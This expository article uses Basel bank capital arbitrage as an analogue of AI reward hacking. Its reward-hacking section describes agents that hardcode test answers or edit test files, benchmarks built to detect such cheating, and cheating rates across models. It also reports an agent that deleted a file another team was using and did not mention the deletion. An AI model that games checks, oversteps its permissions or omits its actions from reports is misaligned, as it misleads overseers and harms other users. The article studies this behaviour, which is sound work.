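# Basel regulatory capital arbitrage as an analogue of reward hacking

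## Bank capital rules, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Regulatory capital arbitrage means restructuring a bank's assets so that the rules require less capital while the bank's economic risk falls little or not at all. It became common in the 1990s, after supervisors in the main financial centres adopted a shared formula for the risk on a bank's books. The formula and its successors are named after Basel, the Swiss city where the committee that wrote them meets. In artificial intelligence (AI), reward hacking occurs when a system obtains a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

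The analogy is that banks gamed the Basel ratio in the way AI systems game a badly specified reward. On this view, rule-makers have a goal, such as banks that can survive their losses, but cannot measure it directly, so they write the rule in terms of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Those subject to the rule then find ways to improve the proxy without serving the goal. How accurate the comparison is depends on what the Basel ratio measured and what banks stood to gain by changing it.

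### What bank capital does

A bank lends mostly other people's money. A bank with $100 million of assets might have $95 million of funding from depositors and other creditors and $5 million from shareholders. The shareholders' $5 million is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. If borrowers fail to repay $3 million, the assets shrink to $97 million, which still covers the $95 million owed to creditors and leaves the shareholders with $2 million. If borrowers fail to repay $7 million, the bank has $93 million of assets against $95 million of debts. It is insolvent, and its creditors, or the public fund that insures the deposits, lose $2 million.

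Capital in this sense is money from shareholders, not a reserve of cash. The bank in the example has lent out its shareholders' $5 million along with everything else. A rule that demands more capital requires a bank to get more of its funding from shareholders and less from depositors and bondholders.

Regulators impose capital rules because banks otherwise have reason to hold too little capital. Shareholders keep the profits from risky loans but can lose no more than they invested. Lenders charge an ordinary company more when it has little capital to absorb losses, but insured depositors have no reason to do so because the insurer will repay them if the bank fails. A bank's failure also harms other banks and the firms that depend on it for credit, and its shareholders do not pay for that harm.

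### The 1988 formula

The simplest rule would set capital at a fixed share of total assets. American regulators used one of this kind in the 1980s. Its weakness is that a government bond then needs as much capital as a loan to a struggling company, so a bank can raise its expected return by switching from the bond to the loan at no cost in capital. In July 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the large industrial countries, agreed on an alternative. It multiplied each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects the asset's supposed riskiness, and added up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. The requirement was then:

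capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

At least half of the minimum, 4% of risk-weighted assets, had to be "tier 1" capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves. Banks could make up the rest with "tier 2" capital, a mixed group of weaker cushions that includes some loan-loss reserves and long-term debt that ranks behind deposits. The main risk weights were 0%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Applied to the bank above, with an invented but ordinary mix of assets, they give the following (the OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries):

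| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgage loans | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 57 |

The bank's capital ratio is 5 ÷ 57, or about 8.8%. It needs $4.56 million of capital and has $5 million, so it passes. Because all of its capital is shareholders' equity, its tier 1 ratio is also 8.8%, more than twice the minimum.

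A bank can raise its capital ratio by increasing its capital or reducing its risk-weighted assets. To get from 8.8% to 10%, this bank could raise $0.7 million from shareholders. It could also keep its capital the same and reduce its risk-weighted assets to $50 million, for instance by exchanging $7 million of company loans for government bonds. The exchange makes the bank safer, and the higher ratio correctly reflects that. The committee intended the formula to work this way, and it does as long as risk weights match risk.

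They followed it loosely. Every loan to a private company counted at 100%, whether the company was among the strongest in the world or close to bankruptcy. Suppose two banks both have the balance sheet in the table and differ only in their $40 million of company loans. Each year 0.1% of the first bank's borrowers default and 5% of the second's do, and each bank loses half of any loan that defaults. Both banks report a capital ratio of 8.8%, but the first can expect to lose $20,000 a year on these loans and the second $1 million, a fifth of its capital.

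The weights also gave odd results across classes. A loan to a top-rated manufacturer required five times as much capital as a loan to any bank in an OECD country, however weak the bank. Bonds of OECD governments required none, whatever the state of the government's finances. Forty loans to firms in a single industry required the same capital as forty loans spread over the whole economy, though the loans to one industry are far more likely to default together. The committee knew that its weights were rough, but it accepted them because it wanted a standard that supervisors in a dozen countries could apply in the same way.

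### Why a bank would want to hold less

In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), the Federal Reserve economist David Jones explained why banks have a reason to exploit a crude capital measure. Bankers generally regard equity as more expensive than debt. When the rules require a bank to hold more equity against an asset than it would choose to, the requirement works like a tax on that asset, and banks look for ways to avoid it, as they would any other tax.

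A hypothetical example shows how much the 8% rule can cost a bank. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 12% and the bank can borrow at 5%. The bank lends $10 million to a very strong company and estimates that $200,000 of capital is enough to cover the risk, but the rule requires $800,000. Funding the extra $600,000 with equity instead of debt costs the bank $42,000 a year, or 0.42% of the loan. That may be most of what the bank hoped to earn, because a strong company can borrow elsewhere at a thin margin. If the bank lends $10 million to a weak company and estimates that it needs $1.2 million of capital, the rule costs it nothing, because it would hold more than the required $800,000 anyway.

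The tax thus falls on safe loans but not on risky ones. A bank can react by turning strong borrowers away and lending more to weak ones. It can also keep the business and change its legal form until the formula gives a lower number. Jones documented this second reaction, above all in securitization, where a bank moves loans into a separate legal entity that pays for them by selling securities backed by the loans.

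Economists dispute the premise that equity costs more than debt. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, in a market without taxes, bankruptcy costs or guarantees, a firm's mix of debt and equity does not affect its total cost of funding. More equity makes each share less risky, so shareholders accept a lower return, and the 12% in the example would fall. Real banks face conditions that favour debt. Most tax systems let a company deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends, and deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue let banks borrow more cheaply than their risk would warrant. A good part of the saving from debt is therefore a transfer from taxpayers, which weakens the case that high capital requirements are costly to society. Jones's account of the motive is unaffected, because a bank responds to its own costs whatever their source.

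### Goodhart's law

Central bankers encountered the general problem before the Basel ratios existed. In the early 1970s, British officials used past data to estimate how the quantity of money moved with incomes and interest rates, and they hoped to control the quantity of money by changing interest rates. The estimates stopped working after a 1971 reform freed banks to compete for business. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, concluded in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* (1975) that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

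Goodhart's law in this form concerns a regularity observed in data. The 1988 risk weights had a weaker basis, since the Basel Committee set them by judgement and negotiation. The link between measured and real risk was already weak when banks put pressure on it.

Later writers have stretched the law to cover almost any measure that goes wrong under use. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, tried to sort the cases. They imagine a regulator with a true goal who can act only on a proxy, and who permits every state of the world in which the proxy reaches some threshold. The Basel rule fits the description almost word for word, with the capital ratio as the proxy and 8% as the threshold. They distinguish four ways in which the proxy and the goal can come apart:

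- In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so that whoever picks the cases with the highest scores also picks cases with large errors in their favour.
- In the extremal type, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal type, the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks and leaves their knowledge as it was.
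- In the adversarial type, another agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's, brings about the collapse.

The types often occur together, and the adversarial type works through the other three. Capital arbitrage is adversarial because the bank is a separate party with its own interest. More exactly, it resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story (probably a legend) that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the regulator attaches an incentive to the proxy, so the agent pursues its old goal plus the proxy. The agent then looks for something that changes the proxy and that the regulator overlooked or assumed was fixed. In the cobra story this was breeding, and for a bank it was the legal form in which it held a loan. The 1988 weights were written for a bank that either owned a loan and bore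 its losses or had sold the loan and bore none, and banks found many arrangements between the two.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage grows with the effort put into optimizing the proxy, so they expect it to be especially severe in AI.

### Reward hacking

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A program scores the system's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This score, called the reward, is a proxy in the same sense as the capital ratio. Designers choose it because a computer can calculate it, which is usually not true of what they want from the system. NIST, the US standards agency, traces reward hacking to this stage of training, where a model can settle on an unintended solution that still earns a high reward.

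Suppose designers want a program that can sort any list of numbers, and they grade each attempt on five test lists. An AI system could write a sorting routine, or it could write a program that recognizes the five lists and prints stored answers. The second program would get full marks even though it cannot sort. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark that gives AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) this kind of opportunity to cheat. The agents are given programming problems from an existing collection, in an environment where they could easily store the test answers in their code or edit the test files.

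*EvilGenie* defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it slightly more broadly as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The broader definition also covers a trained system working for a user, which no longer receives rewards.

Both definitions depend on intent, which makes the behaviour hard to count. Scores don't help, because a successful hack and an honest solution can get the same one. Gabor and colleagues checked the agents' work with extra tests the agents had not seen, a language model judge, and a detector for edited test files. The judge did very well in clear cases, and the extra tests helped only a little. Efroni is more wary of judges, human or machine, and plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect whether an agent has used one.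 This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent that finds a different one may still go unnoticed.

The behaviour is common in current systems, but its frequency varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%, the highest rate (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking among the best models is unreliable. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

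Gray Swan also counts behavior other than score tampering as cheating. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The measurement was accurate, since the space really was free afterwards. This case is closer to what the banks did than the program with five stored answers is, because a bank that restructured its loans could also report its new ratio truthfully.

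## How banks cut their capital requirements without cutting their risk

Regulatory capital arbitrage, as Jones defines it, substantially reduces a bank's risk-weighted assets but hardly changes its economic risk, meaning how much it could lose and how likely the loss is. The bank's capital ratio rises, but it remains about as likely to fail.

A bank that sells loans with no further obligation to the buyer also lowers its risk-weighted assets, but this is not arbitrage, because the buyer takes on the risk of default. Jones also distinguishes arbitrage from "cosmetic capital adjustments", which inflate reported capital without changing risk-weighted assets. A bank can do this by setting aside too little for bad loans. It can also record profits by selling investments that have gained value, while keeping those that have lost value at their old book price.

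Fraud differs from arbitrage as Jones describes it, in which the bank follows the rules and reports its position truthfully. The Pittsburgh banking group PNC did neither in 2001, when it moved $762 million of loans and venture capital investments, many of them in trouble, into three entities created with an insurance company. Accounting rules let PNC leave such an entity off its books only if an independent majority owner had invested substantial capital and bore the risks. In the first deal, PNC put in $365.8 million and the insurer $11.6 million, and yearly fees would return the insurer's stake within four years. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2002), found that PNC had broken the accounting rules and given investors the false impression that its exposure to risky lending was shrinking. PNC settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the Department of Justice's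 *PNC ICLC Corp. Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement with the United States* (2003), a PNC subsidiary then agreed to pay $115 million in restitution and penalties to defer prosecution on a criminal conspiracy charge.

PNC's deals resembled arbitrage economically, since the loans left the balance sheet while much of the risk stayed. Legal scholars disagree about how sharp the boundary of regulatory arbitrage is. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement even on which activities the term covers. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, objects to the habit of calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal", and would also ask whether the people who arranged a deal reasonably believed it deserved the favourable treatment.

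### Keeping the first losses and selling the rest

Jones traces the techniques of the 1990s to three principles. In the simplest, a bank concentrates the credit risk of a loan pool in a small piece, keeps that piece and sells the rest.

His example uses single dollars, which the reader can take as millions. A bank moves $42 of loans into a separate legal entity. The entity raises $40 by selling securities to investors and borrows the other $2 from the bank. Under the contract the investors have first call on whatever the borrowers repay, and the bank gets its $2 back only from what remains. The bank's $2 is the first-loss piece, the claim that bears losses on the pool before any other claim does. The losses then fall as follows:

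| Loss on the pool | Borne by the bank before the deal | Borne by the bank after the deal | Borne by investors after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| $2 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| $5 | $5 | $2 | $3 |

The bank in the example has transferred only losses above $2 to investors. It expects to lose 1% of its loans, or $0.42 on this pool, so losses must reach almost five times the expected level before investors lose anything. Rating agencies therefore often gave such securities one of their two highest ratings.

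The deal still lowers the capital requirement. Under Jones's rules, the bank needs 8% of $42, or $3.36, if it keeps the loans. If it sells them, the first-loss piece counts as recourse, a bank's obligation to cover losses on assets it has sold. US regulators charged capital against recourse dollar for dollar, up to the requirement for the whole pool. The bank therefore needs $2.00 for its $2.00 first-loss piece, which is 40% less than if it had kept the loans.

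Taken alone, this position is fully covered, since the bank can lose no more than $2 on it and must hold $2 of capital against it. The harm is to the cover for the bank's riskier loans. Under a flat 8% rule, the capital that a safe pool does not need helps to cover loans that need more than 8%, and the deal removes $1.36 of that spare capital. For that reason, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a Basel Committee working paper to which Jones contributed, describes most such deals as a refined way of selling off a bank's best assets, in this case the safest claims on its safest loans.

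### Having the entity make the loans

The dollar-for-dollar charge applied only to assets that the bank had owned and sold, so a bank could avoid it by never owning them. In what Jones calls remote origination, the separate entity lent directly to the bank's customers, and the bank supplied the same $2 of protection. Because the bank had sold nothing, regulators classed its protection as a "direct credit substitute" (the category for ordinary guarantees of other people's debts) rather than as recourse, and required capital equal to 8% of its amount. The requirement for the $42 pool fell to 8% of $2, or $0.16.

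Here the position itself is undercapitalized. The bank still bears the first $2 of losses on the pool, and a loss of $1 would be more than six times the capital required against the position.

Jones gives the capital ratios for a bank that starts with $200 of loans, $22 of equity and $2 of loan-loss reserves, and Jackson and colleagues give the balance sheets behind them. The starting tier 1 ratio is 22 ÷ 200, or 11.0%, and the total ratio, which includes the reserves, is 24 ÷ 200, or 12.0%. After the sale with recourse, the bank has $158 of ordinary loans. The dollar-for-dollar charge affects the total ratio as if the $2 first-loss piece were subtracted from capital, so the ratio becomes (24 − 2) ÷ 158, or 13.9%. The table also includes remote origination and, for comparison, an outright sale of $40 of loans.

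| What the bank does | Capital required for the loans moved | Tier 1 ratio | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its loans | $3.36 (on $42) | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Sells $42 of loans and keeps a $2 first-loss piece | $2.00 | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Has the entity make $42 of loans and provides a $2 first-loss piece | $0.16 | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| Sells $40 of loans outright | None | 13.8% | 15.0% |

The last two banks report identical ratios. One has no further interest in the loans it sold, and the other will absorb the first $2 of losses on a $42 pool. Their ratios match because the first-loss piece carries the same weight as $2 of ordinary loans, although it concentrates nearly all the likely losses of a pool 21 times its size. (A sentence in Jones's appendix classes this protection as recourse. It must be a slip, since his main text gives the 8% charge, and a total ratio of 15.0% is possible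 only at that charge.)

Banks used remote origination mainly for conduits, bank-sponsored entities that hold long-term assets and fund them with short-term asset-backed commercial paper. Jackson and colleagues found that virtually all programmes for issuing such paper had this structure. In November 2001 US regulators published a rule that treated recourse and direct credit substitutes more alike. The OCC, which supervises national banks, sent out the rule with a bulletin, *Risk-Based Capital* (2001).

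### Protection that did not count as a guarantee

A bank could sometimes avoid even the $0.16 by protecting investors in a way that the rules did not treat as a guarantee. The main example is early amortization, which was used with credit card debt. Suppose investors own $40 of a $100 pool of card balances and the bank owns the other $60. Normally they share losses in proportion, and the entity uses the investors' part of each repayment to buy new balances, so their stake stays at $40. But if losses pass a set level, then under the contract, repayments go to the investors until they have recovered their money. Cardholders keep spending, and the bank has to fund the new balances itself. Once the investors have received their $40, the bank owns the whole pool, just as its borrowers are starting to default.

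Nobody in this arrangement promises to cover a loss, so the rules required no capital for it. If investors accept such a clause instead of a first-loss piece, the capital requirement for the $42 pool falls to zero.

Early amortization deprives a bank of a source of funds when it most needs one. Banks therefore often rescued their pools before the clause took effect, although no contract obliged them to. Calomiris and Mason (2003), in *Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage*, date the first known rescue to May 1991, when Citibank supported its card pools. They report at least ten more between November 1995 and March 1997, all with the approval of bank regulators. Because of such unwritten support, or implicit recourse, a bank may bear more of the losses than the table shows. The contract assigns $3 of a $5 loss to the investors, but a bank that wants to sell them securities again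 may decide to pay that too.

From 1996 US regulators warned that a bank giving such support would have to hold capital against the entire pool, but they rarely acted on the warning. One exception was NextBank, a credit card lender that had been covering its pools' losses from unpaid debts by labelling them as fraud losses, which a bank was allowed to absorb. In autumn 2001 regulators ruled that the credit risk had never left the bank, and the loans went back on its balance sheet. Risk-weighted assets rose by 35%, and the capital ratio fell within a quarter from 17.35% to 5.38%. The rise in risk-weighted assets alone would have lowered the ratio only to about 12.9%, so the bank's capital must also have shrunk by more than half. The federal deposit insurer later seized NextBank. Calomiris and Mason regard the ruling as an aberration, because regulators left the same practice alone at other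 banks.

Banks could also do some arbitrage without a separate entity. A three-month loan to a first-rate company required 8% capital. If the bank instead bought the company's three-month commercial paper and held it in its trading account, a 1997 amendment to the Basel rules cut the requirement to as little as 0.25%. A loan to a bank in a country outside the mostly OECD group that the rules favoured had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for 13 months and 20% if it ran for 11. Jackson and colleagues found more short-term lending to banks in countries outside the group than to banks in equally rated countries inside it, as one would expect if lenders were responding to the weights.

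### How much arbitrage there was

Neither banks' published accounts nor their reports to regulators contained enough detail to measure arbitrage directly. Federal Reserve staff instead added up the outstanding securities and commercial paper issued by entities that the ten largest US bank holding companies sponsored, excluding any backed by mortgages. Jones puts the March 1998 total at more than $200 billion. This averaged over 25% of the companies' risk-weighted loans and approached half at several of them.

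The figure measures how much these companies had securitized and is only a rough guide to how much capital they saved. At a risk weight of 100%, $200 billion of loans would have required $16 billion of capital. The companies saved that amount minus the capital they held against the pieces they kept. Some of the deals also had other purposes, such as cheaper debt or a wider range of lenders, and would have gone ahead even under a perfect capital rule. But the figure omits mortgages, privately placed securities, whole loans sold to other investors and arbitrage through credit derivatives (contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults). It also covers only American companies. Market reports suggested that Canadian, European and Japanese banks were doing the same on a significant scale, much of it with money raised in the United States.

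### The best loans leave

Jones attributes arbitrage to the gap between economic risk and the regulators' measure of it. Large banks estimated for themselves how much capital each loan needed. In *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech given as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Greenspan (1998) put the range for company loans at less than 1% to well over 30%. The Basel requirement was 8% for all company loans.

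In ordinary arbitrage, people buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy argues that trading does not close the gap in regulatory arbitrage, because the difference in cost comes from the rule and lasts as long as the rule does. A bank that has profited from securitizing one pool of assets has the same reason to securitize the next. Jones therefore doubted that regulators could solve the problem by closing off techniques one at a time while the gap remained.

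He worried most about which loans banks would securitize. Rating agencies asked for a larger first-loss piece when the loans were weaker. For good consumer and company loans, less than 4% of the pool could be enough, which at least halved the capital requirement. For a pool so weak that the agencies wanted 10%, the dollar-for-dollar charge would be capped at 8%, so the bank would have paid its lawyers and bankers without lowering its capital requirement. Banks therefore had the most to gain by securitizing their safest loans and keeping the others.

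A hypothetical bank has $100 million of company loans. It estimates that half of them need 2% capital and the other half 14%, for a total of $8 million. The Basel rule requires 8% for every loan, which gives the same total but doesn't match the bank's estimate for any individual loan. If the bank sells the safer half, the rule requires only $4 million for the rest, while the bank estimates that it needs $7 million. With $5 million of capital, it would report a ratio of 10% but have $2 million less than it estimates it needs. Greenspan described the extreme case, in which a bank keeps only the loans that need more than 8%.

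Home mortgages offer some evidence that lenders did sort loans in this way. *Does regulatory capital arbitrage, reputation, or asymmetric information drive securitization?* (2005) compares mortgages that lenders securitized with those they kept, and the securitized ones defaulted less. The result is consistent with both capital arbitrage and a concern for reputation, since a lender that sells bad loans will soon have trouble finding buyers. It is evidence against the idea that lenders used their better knowledge of borrowers to unload the riskiest loans on investors.

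It is harder to say whether banks as a whole became riskier. Major banks in the large industrial countries raised their average capital ratio from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Some of the increase was real, since several studies found that firmly applied standards made weak banks rebuild their capital faster. Jackson and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers and found no reliable evidence either way on whether the rules had encouraged risk-taking. Researchers could not see how risky the loans within a single risk-weight class were, which is where any change would have occurred. Their working group did conclude that the ratios had started to lose their meaning for some banks.

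### Arbitrage as a safety valve

Jones argued against simply banning the practice, because arbitrage acts as a "safety valve" where a requirement is far above what a loan's risk justifies. Greenspan had made the same case two years earlier. Securitization lets a bank keep lending to strong companies, with a requirement closer to the real risk. A ban would leave the badly set requirement in place and drive the safest borrowers away from banks.

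Greenspan acknowledged that the safety valve costs money, because banks pay for legal and financial work whose only purpose is to undo a rule. Banks also use it only when a requirement is too high, since they have no reason to correct one that is too low. If a flat rule is right on average and banks correct only the requirements that are too high, the average requirement ends up too low for the risks. The argument for the safety valve is therefore convincing for a single safe loan but much weaker for a bank's whole balance sheet.

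Calomiris and Mason tested the benign view on credit card banks, using data for 1996 and 2000. They reasoned that a bank abusing the public safety net would hold as little capital as it could against the risks it retained. Instead, they found that securitizing banks held substantially more than the legal minimum, and that the ratio of their capital to all the loans they managed, on and off the balance sheet, followed the market's view of their risk. They concluded that investors were setting the capital standard and that regulators' concerns about this kind of avoidance were overstated. The study also confirms that much of the risk stayed with the banks, so the dispute is about whether the arbitrage did harm. Both years fell within a long economic expansion, so the data cannot show whether the capital that satisfied investors would have been enough in a severe downturn.

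## Evidence from the 2007–2009 crisis and from later capital rules

The severe downturn missing from the credit card data began in August 2007, when investors stopped lending to many bank-sponsored conduits. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied why banks had set up conduits and who bore the losses. They used reports by the rating agency Moody's on nearly every conduit from January 2001 to December 2009, and records of 777,758 sales of commercial paper in 2007 and early 2008.

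### How a liquidity guarantee worked

A typical conduit bought highly rated assets that matured in three to five years. It funded them by selling commercial paper due within 30 days, mainly to money market funds, and repaid each batch by selling another. The conduit could not repay its investors if nobody bought the next batch, so the sponsoring bank nearly always gave a guarantee.

The wording of the guarantee determined how much capital the bank needed. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay off maturing paper whether or not the conduit's assets had defaulted, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US regulators took this to cover a shortage of buyers but not bad loans, and at first required no capital for it.

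In practice the liquidity guarantee covered bad loans too, because they met the contracts' definition of default too late to be excluded. Rated assets usually counted as in default only once a rating agency had downgraded them below investment grade, and unrated assets only once late payments had passed a set level. Both took time, while half of the outstanding paper had a maturity of 28 days or less. Investors who heard bad news could refuse to buy new paper and collect full repayment from the bank before the assets were formally in default, leaving the bank with the assets and their losses.

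The exemption for these guarantees nearly ended after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debt in similar entities, went bankrupt in 2001. US accounting standard-setters moved to put conduits on their sponsors' balance sheets, which would have subjected the conduits' assets to the full capital requirement. In July 2004 the bank regulators permanently excluded conduit assets from risk-weighted assets and set the charge for a liquidity guarantee at a tenth of the normal one. To guarantee $100 million of company loans, a bank then needed $0.8 million of capital, up from zero under the exemption but below the $8 million that the full requirement would have demanded.

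The exemption did not cover another US requirement, a minimum ratio of tier 1 capital to total assets. Banks could keep a conduit out of total assets by selling its "expected loss" to an outside investor. Defaults had been so rare that the expected loss was roughly 0.1% of the conduit's assets, and the bank kept the risk of any larger losses. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

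### Evidence about motive

Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and grew rapidly again after the 2004 decision. It rose from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, greatly increased their use of liquidity guarantees after the exemption, while mortgage lenders and structured finance firms did not. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and Acharya and colleagues found that banks there sponsored no conduits. Many kinds of credit were booming after 2004, so the timing alone would be weak evidence, but a general boom does not explain the differences between types of sponsor.

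A second test compared 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets from 2000 to 2006. If banks used conduits to save capital, those with little equity should have used them more. Banks with less equity relative to total assets did sponsor more paper with liquidity guarantees. Such paper averaged 25.2% of a bank's equity, and a rise of one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) in the ratio of equity to assets was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in that figure. The link with the regulatory tier 1 ratio was much weaker and not statistically significant. Acharya and colleagues, citing Goodhart's law, expected this because conduits improved the regulatory ratio and so hid the shortage of capital that had led banks to use them.

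They also repeated the test for credit guarantees, which carried nearly the same risk but saved no capital, and found no significant link with either ratio. This supports their case less than it seems to, because banks rarely gave credit guarantees, which makes the estimates imprecise, and because the estimated effect in the main specification is larger, relative to the average, than for liquidity guarantees.

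A calculation of profits is more persuasive. The few banks that reported the figures earned about 0.10% a year on their conduit commitments. Acharya and colleagues assume that equity costs five percentage points more than short-term debt, so holding 8% capital against the commitments would have cost 0.40% a year and turned the profit into a loss of 0.30%. Five points may be too high, but any premium above 1.25 points would have wiped out the profit.

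### Who bore the losses

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the spread between the interest rate on overnight commercial paper issued by conduits and the federal funds rate rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. By December, investors had cut their holdings of conduit paper from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

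Investors mainly pulled out of paper with the weaker guarantees. One such guarantee let the conduit postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default. Another covered only part of the debt of a structured investment vehicle (SIV), a conduit that also sold longer-term debt without a guarantee. In the four months after August 9, the amount of outstanding paper with either of these guarantees fell by roughly half relative to paper with liquidity guarantees. Investors treated liquidity guarantees and credit guarantees similarly.

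| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 ($ billion) | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 204 | 0% |
| Liquidity | 844 | 0% |
| Extendible paper | 243 | 7.4% |
| SIV | 104 | 16.6% |
| All | 1,396 | 2.5% |

Nobody published the total losses on conduit assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%, which makes their totals only illustrative. At those rates, sponsors would have lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors only $2 billion to $5 billion. The paper's introduction attributes all of the sponsors' losses to commercial banks, but its detailed results give those banks $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion. The finding that sponsors bore nearly all of the losses is firmer because it rests on recorded defaults.

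Share prices support the same conclusion. Among 88 listed banks, shares in a bank whose conduits had commercial paper outstanding equal to its equity fell 1.1 percentage points more over the three days around August 9, 2007, than shares in a bank with no conduits. The researchers found no such difference from January to July.

Some banks could not honour their guarantees without help. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank had sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper with $1.3 billion of tier 1 capital and needed a rescue on August 17, 2007. The perfect record of the liquidity guarantees is thus partly due to rescues, which shifted some of the risk that investors had avoided to the public.

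### Other explanations

Researchers disagree about how much of this to attribute to capital rules. The abstract of the working paper *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2012) called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits. The published version calls it "an important motive", which is easier to defend because none of the tests measures how many conduits banks would have set up under a perfect capital rule.

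Banks may instead keep risk because they know more about their loans than investors do. Calomiris and Mason develop this idea for credit cards. Investors can see cardholders' credit scores, but only the bank knows how it attracted them, and a low introductory rate may draw in worse borrowers than an airline-miles offer does. Investors who fear hidden bad risks will pay less for the loans, so bearing the risk itself can cost the bank less. By voluntarily supporting a troubled pool, the bank also shows investors that it still thinks the business is worth keeping. On this view, the bank hides its support only because open support would bring a full capital charge.

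The securitizing banks in the sample held capital averaging 10.2% of balance-sheet assets, against 9.2% for other card banks. Adding securitized card loans to assets lowers their ratio to about 8%, below that of the other banks. The evidence for 2000 comes from only seven banks, all of which securitized.

The theory fits conduits less well. It can explain why a bank would keep some of the risk, but keeping nearly all of it makes sense mainly for assets of doubtful quality, and most conduit assets had top ratings. The theory also does not explain why banks chose liquidity guarantees over credit guarantees when both left them with almost the same risk, whereas the capital charge does.

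Arbitrage explains less fully why banks held the highly rated mortgage securities that caused many of the early losses. In November 2001 US regulators cut the risk weight on privately issued securitizations with one of the two highest ratings to 20%, as Miller (2017) notes in *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis*. The same rule brought the capital treatment of recourse and direct credit substitutes closer together. A bank then needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of home mortgages, but only $1.6 million for the same amount of top-rated securities backed by them.

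If that saving had been decisive, most banks would have bought such securities. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, found that the median US bank holding company had less than 0.2% of its assets in them, while Citigroup had 10.7%, or about $201 billion, including off-balance-sheet holdings. Holdings rose with a bank's own securitization business, perhaps because the bank had unsold securities or kept some to reassure buyers. The 2011 version, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?*, favored the second explanation. The 2012 version also allows for arbitrage, if the banks that securitized were also those that benefited most from saving capital.

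Conduits explain how losses on mortgage securities reached banks that seemed to have passed the risk on, but not why so many mortgages went bad. They also do not explain the losses on loans that banks held openly, or the run on the short-term loans that funded securities dealers. Even if banks had held full capital against conduits, the conduits would still have depended on investors who could leave within weeks. For the 30 largest sponsors, an 8% capital charge would have meant holding $69 billion more capital, an increase of 6.1%. Acharya and colleagues concede that this would not have covered every possible loss, but argue that its main effect would have been to make conduits unprofitable, so banks would probably not have set them up.

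### Letting banks measure the risk

By 2007 European countries were adopting Basel II, which was meant to remove the gap between measured and real risk that Jones had blamed for arbitrage. Large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a formula turned the estimates into risk weights. A loan to a strong company would need little capital, so a bank would have less reason to move it elsewhere.

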